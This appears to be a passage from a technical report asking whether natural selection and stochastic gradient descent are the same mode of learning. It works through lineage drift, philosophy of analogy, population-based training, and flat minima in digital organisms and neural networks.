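With a constant variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the formula for $W$ gives drift of variance $\mu^2$. *Direct From Darwin* doesn't derive a long-run distribution for this case, so the following calculation is this report's own. In small steps, a process with average movement $a\,\nabla\ln F$ and noise variance $b$ has a stationary density proportional to $F^{2a/b}$. For the network with the Metropolis rule, $a=\beta\mu^2/2$ and $b=\mu^2$, which correctly gives the exponent $\beta$. For the lineage, $a=\sigma^2$ and $b=\mu^2$, so

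$$p(\theta)\propto F(\theta)^{\,2\sigma^2/\mu^2}.$$

This looks like a tempered posterior with a flat prior, fitness as the likelihood and a temperature of $\mu^2/2\sigma^2$. The resemblance requires a fixed fitness function that keeps lineages within a limited region. The group must also be much narrower than the population, or selection would remove a noticeable part of the variance that mutation adds.

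But the observer chooses $\sigma^2$. Suppose log fitness has a single peak with curvature $-1$, and $\mu^2$ is 0.0001. Three observers who follow groups of different widths in the same population would find these distributions:

| Variance of the group, $\sigma^2$ | Exponent | Long-run variance of the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.0005 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.05 |

In every case, the variance of the whole population settles at about 0.01, where selection removes as much variance as mutation adds. Lineages chosen at random vary much more. Most of those that stray from the peak leave few descendants, so they have little effect on the population's variance, but the table gives them full weight. A biologist who traced a living organism's ancestors would see yet another pattern, because those ancestors all belonged to a lineage that survived.

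The temperature is therefore not a property of the population. In the theory of free fitness, by contrast, the exponent depends on population size, which is the same under any choice of bookkeeping, and drift is real sampling error in a finite population. In the lineage model, the population is infinite, its only randomness comes from changes in the environment, and drift arises only from following one part of it.

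*Direct From Darwin* illustrates the difference with a maze in which all corridors are equally fit and the walls are lethal. A single lineage escapes only by drifting, but the whole population spreads along every corridor through mutation and reaches the exit at a predictable time.

### What the theorems leave out

The four theorems about specific evolving systems differ most in what evolves and where the randomness comes from:

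| Theorem | What evolves | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Whitelam and colleagues | One network under a Metropolis rule | Mutation, equally strong in every direction |
| Kucharavy and colleagues | One network that gives way to its best mutant | Batches of data, and the choice of mutants |
| Raab and colleagues | An infinite population under selection alone | None |
| *Direct From Darwin* | One lineage in an infinite asexual population | Changing environments, and drift |

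None of these theorems includes recombination. A child with two parents belongs to two lineages, so a sexual population doesn't divide into groups that evolve separately. But recombination can also make evolution more like gradient descent. If it mixes genes thoroughly and all mutations have tiny, independent effects, several mutations can spread at once without interfering with one another. On average, each moves the population along the gradient, and so does their sum. These assumptions exclude genes that work only in combination and the splitting of one species into two. Lande's equation can also describe sexual populations if $G$ includes only the variation that parents reliably pass on.

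Frequency dependence is a more basic problem because there may be no fixed landscape to climb. Suppose the plants from the earlier example compete for light, and each centimetre above the current average height raises fitness by 5%. Relative fitness is the same as before, so the mean height still rises by 0.2 cm per generation. The Price equation holds and each generation looks like a gradient step, but mean fitness never changes, because the average that plants are compared with rises too. The lineage model also fails here, since each group's growth depends on all the others.

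All the theorems that involve a slope also assume that each change is small. A slope can't approximate the effect of a mutation that deletes a gene, and DNA changes in discrete steps, one letter at a time. *Direct From Darwin* replies that biologists have long treated traits such as height as continuous, which is reasonable when many genes each have a small effect. Whitelam and colleagues found that a network may still learn with larger mutations, but it no longer follows the path of gradient descent.

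The difference in noise is clearest when a network fits all its training data. In the earlier example with the data pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), SGD stops permanently at $\theta=2$. A network that mutates under the Metropolis rule and a lineage with a constant variance both keep moving around that point. The version that keeps only the best mutant would also stop if it could keep the current network when every mutant was worse.

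## Does a shared equation make training and evolution the same process?

The results so far can serve as premises in a larger argument:

1. Natural selection has the form of Bayesian inference.
2. SGD has the form of Bayesian inference.
3. Processes that share a form share a mode of learning.
4. So evolution and network training are one mode of learning.

Natural selection and SGD each match Bayesian inference only under restrictive conditions, and they match different parts of it. Selection matches the updating rule, whereas SGD at best matches the posterior in its long-run distribution. Someone who thinks training and evolution are the same process can instead appeal to the long-run distribution of a finite population, or leave Bayes out and rely on the theorems that recast evolution as gradient descent. The main dispute is whether sharing a mathematical form is enough to make two processes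 learn in the same way.

Without some restriction, a shared equation does not make training and evolution the same process. The shares of a total balance held in three savings accounts can follow the replicator equation exactly, but compound interest is not a form of learning. Anyone who argues that the shared equation makes training and evolution the same process has to explain why it matters more there than in savings accounts.

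### The case for one mode of learning

One explanation is that evolution doesn't depend on what the evolving things are made of. *Direct From Darwin* holds that Darwin's theory applies wherever there is inheritance, variation and differential reproduction, and that neural networks can qualify. Digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for limited resources, support this view because they evolve without DNA. The psychologist Dedre Gentner similarly defines two things as analogous if the same system of relations holds in both, however different their elements are (Gentner 2025, *Analogy*).

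A second argument starts from a puzzle in biology. Selection can't favour a trait because it will be useful later, yet some organisms seem well placed to produce useful new variants. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, point out that learning theory already explains how step-by-step adaptation to past experience can guide future behaviour, and they suggest that evolution may learn in this sense. Suppose that past environments always favoured animals whose left and right legs were equally long, and that a single gene came to control the length of both. One mutation can then lengthen both legs at once. The genome has captured a regularity of past environments, which helps the animals' descendants adapt to new ones.

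In a popular essay for The Conversation, *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2016), Watson adds that when a complex organ such as the eye is easy to evolve, this may be because earlier evolution had found good building blocks.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman compares training with human evolution, and human learning with in-context learning, in which a trained language model picks up a task from its prompt without changing its parameters. Training needs far more text than any person reads, and training on a new skill can wipe out an old one. Both facts seem less strange if training corresponds to the billions of years over which evolution stored ancestral experience in DNA, rather than to a childhood.

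Buckman concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a language model's parameters can take up far more data than the human genome can hold. The genome's three billion letters carry at most 0.75 gigabytes, while 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each take up 200 gigabytes. A model at the start of a conversation is also far more capable than a newborn.

Buckman uses "learning" to mean what a person does in a lifetime, whereas Watson and Szathmáry use it to mean any gradual adaptation that uses past experience. If the word had only one meaning and both arguments established identities, they would contradict each other. Gradient descent would be evolution and evolution would be learning, so gradient descent would be learning, which Buckman's title denies.

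Neither argument depends on evolution and SGD working in the same way. Buckman compares two pairs, each with a slow process that shapes a system and a fast process that the system then carries out. The slow processes could share this role and still differ in everything else. Watson and Szathmáry's proposal is about what evolution can achieve, and different mechanisms can achieve the same thing.

### Water in a pipe and current in a wire

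The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished formal from material analogy. Two systems are formally analogous if they are interpretations of the same theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of water and electricity. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant. Doubling the pressure doubles the flow, just as doubling the voltage doubles the current. But water pours out of a cut pipe, while current stops flowing in a cut wire. This difference can't be derived from the shared equation, which describes only intact pipes and wires.

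A material analogy rests on observable similarities, such as those between an echo and a reflection, which people noticed long before they had theories of sound and light. Hesse thought a good argument from analogy needs such similarities, a causal link between them and the feature it predicts, and no essential difference between the two systems. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid with great success, but in Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved.

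These requirements are too strict as general rules. Mathematicians argue successfully from purely formal analogies. Benjamin Franklin knew that lightning and laboratory electricity shared twelve properties, and from this he predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, without knowing what connected the properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that the conclusion one wants to draw determines which differences are essential.

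This last objection helps in comparing evolution and SGD. A biologist can use the arithmetic of a gradient step to calculate how much the average height of a plant population will change in one generation, even though plants are not parameters. But a mode of learning is a mechanism, so anyone arguing that two modes are the same has to compare their causes, much as Jodoin demanded of the analogy between evolution and physics.

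Selection and SGD cause change in different ways, because selection needs genetic variation to act on. If a farmer replaces a varied field of plants with genetically identical ones, selection can't change their average height until new mutations appear, however large the advantage of being taller. SGD only ever has one candidate at a time, but it can still change that candidate because it calculates a slope from the data.

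### The same problem, a different procedure

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a system that processes information can be described at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For example, two people solve the same problem by different procedures if one sorts a pack of cards by inserting each card in its place and the other starts by making a pile for each suit. A computer that copies either person's method uses the same procedure with different parts.

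Suchow and colleagues give two examples from psychology. They model visual memory as a particle filter, in which 48 competing copies of remembered items gradually die out or spread. They model creative search with a version of the Metropolis rule, which holds one idea at a time. A person might search this way for a word that goes with "surprise", "line" and "birthday", and arrive at "party". Both procedures can approximate a posterior, but only the particle filter has a population.

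| Comparison | Problem | Procedure | Physical parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and digital organisms | Same | Same | Different |
| Particle filter and Metropolis rule on one computer | Same | Different | Same |
| Evolving population and one run of SGD | Same in special cases | Different | Different |

Digital organisms are good evidence that evolution doesn't depend on what its parts are made of. But they follow the same procedure as biological organisms, in that they vary, copy themselves and compete, so they aren't evidence that a system with a different procedure would also be evolving. Substrate independence therefore doesn't justify inferring a shared mode of learning from a shared equation.

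A shared posterior usually means that two processes solve the same problem. The theorems that equate evolution with gradient descent show a closer match, because the average path is the same as well as the result. Even then, the procedures differ in how much computation they need. Testing a small change to each weight of a network with 10,000 weights takes about 10,000 evaluations of the loss. Backpropagation, the method programmers use to calculate gradients, finds all the slopes with roughly as much computation as three evaluations. Buckman describes backpropagation as a much more efficient way to calculate the same update.

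One could instead define a mode of learning by the problem it solves. The argument would then be valid wherever the theorems hold, but its conclusion would be modest. Random search that keeps only networks that fit the data would also count as the same mode of learning as SGD whenever both approximated the same posterior, even though random search does not use the networks it rejects to choose the next ones.

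### Which kinds of training contain selection?

Biologists' best-known test for whether something evolves by natural selection comes from Richard Lewontin, who required variation among individuals, differences in how many offspring they leave, and heredity. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, revises this test, defining evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to heritable variation among its members that causes them to reproduce at different rates.

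Natural selection requires that a trait cause the difference in reproduction. If the taller plants in a field leave more offspring by accident, or because they also have deeper roots and only the roots matter in a drought, average height still rises. In both cases, the covariance between height and offspring in the Price equation is the same as it would be if height itself were useful. Godfrey-Smith concludes that existing equations can't state the causal condition in general form, and that a sentence in plain words does it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* likewise holds that a statement of unequal reproduction that doesn't specify the cause is not yet Darwin's theory. An equation that can't distinguish selection from accident can hardly show that SGD is selection.

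Some common objections to calling SGD evolution fail by this test. Godfrey-Smith doesn't require variation to be random, so the usefulness of gradient directions doesn't by itself disqualify SGD, although selection explains less when variation already tends toward useful changes. It also doesn't matter that a programmer chose the goal, because the difference between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance here. The standard summaries don't require perfect inheritance either, as Bourrat (2019) notes.

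A single SGD run lacks a population. Each list of parameters closely resembles the previous one, which is a kind of heredity. But there is only one list at a time, and each has exactly one successor, so no list can out-reproduce another.

The components that a two-layer linear network learns don't form an evolving population, because nothing copies them. Each component at first grows in proportion to its own strength, much as a type with constant fitness grows in proportion to its numbers. But the component grows by becoming stronger, as a savings account grows by earning interest.

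An ensemble of separate training runs does have variation, since different starting points and batches produce different networks. Reproduction is still missing, because a good run leaves no more successors than a bad one. Training 20 networks and keeping the best is what Godfrey-Smith calls culling. Culling can be part of evolution by natural selection, but culling alone isn't enough, because the survivors don't reproduce. Godfrey-Smith admits that where to draw this line is partly a matter of choice.

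Population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, adds the missing step. Several networks train side by side, and at intervals the program replaces the worst with copies of the best, usually with small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Suppose four networks have accuracies of 90%, 88%, 84% and 70%. Selection replaces the worst with a copy of the best, which raises the average from 83% to 88%. If another round of SGD then adds one point to each network, the average reaches 89%.

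| System | Variation among members | Differences in reproduction | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD run | No | No | From each step to the next |
| Separate runs | Yes | No | Within each run |
| Population-based training | Yes | Yes, caused by performance | Yes, by copying |

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* treats being a Darwinian population as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, inheritance is reliable, variation is plentiful, and success depends on individuals' characteristics rather than luck. Population-based training has all these features, though it may involve only a few dozen networks, and much of the improvement comes from SGD between rounds of copying. Kucharavy and colleagues' algorithm, which keeps the best of many mutants, also qualifies, but the theorem linking it to SGD doesn't imply that SGD has a population of mutants.

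### Survival of the flattest

Even if the mechanisms differ, the analogy could be useful by carrying a prediction from one field to the other. The most promising candidate concerns flatness. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes an experiment in which 40 ancestors each founded two populations in identical environments, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the main genotype from the low-mutation population came to copy itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower genotype won in every pair once the rate was high enough. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) reports that in two of the pairs, the loser copied itself more than ten times as fast as the winner when there were no mutations.

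The slower genotypes won because mutations did them less harm. They were on lower but flatter fitness peaks, where most mutants are nearly as fit as their parents. In the simplest model, every mutation is either harmless or lethal, and a strain grows at the rate

$$\sigma\,e^{-\alpha\mu},$$

where $\sigma$ is its copying speed, $\mu$ is the mutation rate and $\alpha$ measures how vulnerable its offspring are. Wilke and Adami compare a strain that copies itself 10% faster with one that is half as vulnerable:

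| Mutation rate, $\mu$ | Fast strain ($\sigma=1.1$, $\alpha=0.4$) | Robust strain ($\sigma=1$, $\alpha=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Above a mutation rate of about 0.48, the robust strain takes over. A single robust mutant can also invade an established fast strain, and its chance of doing so depends mainly on how well its mutated descendants would fare and little on its own copying speed. The competition is therefore between families of related mutants.

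### Does SGD prefer flat minima?

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly when the weights change. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) argued that SGD is exponentially more likely to settle in flat minima than in sharp ones. Kucharavy and colleagues later likened flat minima to flat fitness peaks.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested the role of noise. They trained a network on handwritten digits with batches of 50, and at various times branched off copies that continued training with the full dataset. Without batch noise, each copy settled at the bottom of the valley it was already in. Copies that branched off later ended in flatter valleys and had lower test loss, until a point after which all copies reached similar solutions. SGD had therefore moved between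 valleys early in training and then become stuck. Across a range of learning rates and batch sizes, with 20 runs for each combination, stronger noise delayed this freezing and led to flatter final valleys, but test accuracy hardly changed.

Their explanation is that gradient noise is stronger where the loss curves more sharply. Suppose two valleys are equally deep, but one is twice as sharp and so has twice the noise. If the barrier between them is 4 times the effective temperature in the flat valley, it is only 2 times the temperature in the sharp one. Escape rates fall exponentially with this ratio, so SGD leaves the sharp valley about 7 times ($e^2$) as readily as the flat one. Doubling the noise in both valleys halves the ratios to 2 and 1, and SGD then leaves the sharp valley only about 2.7 times as readily. Stronger noise therefore weakens the preference for flatness at any given stage.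 It helps SGD end up in a flat valley only because it keeps SGD moving until later in training, when the valleys differ more in how easy they are to leave.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the stationary distribution. Under a simplifying assumption about curvature, if two minima have the same loss and one is half as sharp, the flatter one is more probable by a factor of about $2^{d/2}$ for $d$ parameters, or about $10^{15}$ for 100 parameters. Here too, the preference strengthens as the ratio of learning rate to batch size falls. In the digital organisms, by contrast, a higher mutation rate favoured the flatter peak.

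The definition of sharpness in that paper also deals with an old problem, explained by Huang and Deng, that rescaling a network's weights can change its measured flatness without changing its predictions. For example, the model $y=uwx$ makes the same predictions at $(u, w) = (10, 0.1)$ as at $(1, 1)$, but the sum of the curvatures is about 50 times larger at $(10, 0.1)$.

Another 2026 paper, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues), disputes that SGD seeks flatness at all. It studies deep linear networks trained on labels with random errors, where infinitely many weight settings fit equally well and some are arbitrarily sharp. At small learning rates, SGD picks, to a good approximation, the settings with the least gradient noise. These are also the flattest settings only if the label errors are equally strong in every output.

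The reason is that sharpness counts the sensitivity of every output equally, while gradient noise gives more weight to outputs with noisier labels. SGD therefore makes the noisy outputs less sensitive to the weights, even if the others become more sensitive. For a two-layer network that learns to reproduce two inputs, the lowest possible sharpness is 8. The formula from Xu and colleagues gives the following results for SGD:

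| Ratio of the label errors' standard deviations | Final sharpness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 146 |

The final sharpness doesn't depend on where training starts. In the middle row, a run that starts at a sharpness of 5 gets sharper and one that starts at 50 gets flatter, but both end at the same sharpness. Multilayer, recurrent and transformer networks also became sharper as the label errors became more uneven. In a linear network, switching from batches to the full dataset stopped the sharpening, which confirms that batch noise was the cause.

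The effect of randomness also depends on where it enters. *Absorbing state dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2024) compares two methods for arranging tightly packed particles. When each step used a random part of the energy, as in SGD, smaller batches led to flatter minima. When the particles instead followed the slope of the total energy, and only the choice of which ones moved was random, smaller batches led to sharper minima.

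The benefits of flatness in evolution also don't automatically carry over to training. At a high mutation rate, a robust genotype has more surviving descendants, which is enough for it to outcompete other genotypes. A flat minimum is useful only if the network does well on new data, and *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that flat minima can do badly even in simple convex problems. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that sharpness should be judged by the complexity of the function a network has learned, since some tasks may need a sharper solution.

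### How to tell a common mechanism from a coincidence

Both effects weaken without noise. A common mechanism would explain this, but so would two unrelated mechanisms that both need noise. Gradient descent can also avoid sharp minima without noise. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, it overshoots any minimum with a curvature above 20 and can't settle there, however low the loss is there.

A better test would change the noise without changing the landscape. In the model from Xu and colleagues, moving random errors from one output's labels to another's, while keeping their total variance the same, doesn't change the average loss at any setting of the weights. It therefore wouldn't change the fitness landscape for a population of networks that mutate at random and reproduce according to their loss on the whole dataset. The population should keep favouring the same flat region, whereas SGD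 should move to a different one. If both moved in the same way, it would be surprising evidence for a common mechanism.

Another test would use minima of different depths. Survival of the flattest is striking because the winner is on a lower peak, whereas most of the evidence on SGD compares minima that fit the training data about equally well. Suppose a sharp minimum has a loss of 0.10 and curvatures that sum to 100, while a flat one has a loss of 0.12 and curvatures that sum to 10. A random change with variance $v$ in every weight raises the expected loss by half of $v$ times the sum of the curvatures:

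| Variance of mutations, $v$ | Loss after mutation, sharp | Loss after mutation, flat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.105 | 0.1205 |
| 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.125 |

Population-based training could reproduce the biological effect if the program also mutated each copy's weights before comparing the networks. Without any other training, the flat family should begin to win at a mutation variance of around 0.0004, though repeated rounds of mutation and selection would shift the exact value. Under SGD, which minimum wins depends on the gradient noise in each valley, the barrier between the valleys and how long training lasts, as well as on the curvatures and losses.

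Kucharavy and colleagues suggest a different kind of common cause, redundancy in the solutions themselves. A network that recognises a pattern through several redundant features loses little when one of them changes, and the same may be true of a genome with redundant instructions. They note that wide layers and dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, both encourage redundancy and seem to make minima flatter. Wilke and Adami report that digital organisms became more robust even when their genomes couldn't grow. The organisms apparently recoded information in a more fault-tolerant way, but Wilke and Adami didn't know exactly how. Researchers could test the redundancy explanation by disabling the redundant parts of robust genomes and of networks at flat minima. If both became fragile, evolution and SGD would have found similar solutions, though not necessarily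 in the same way.
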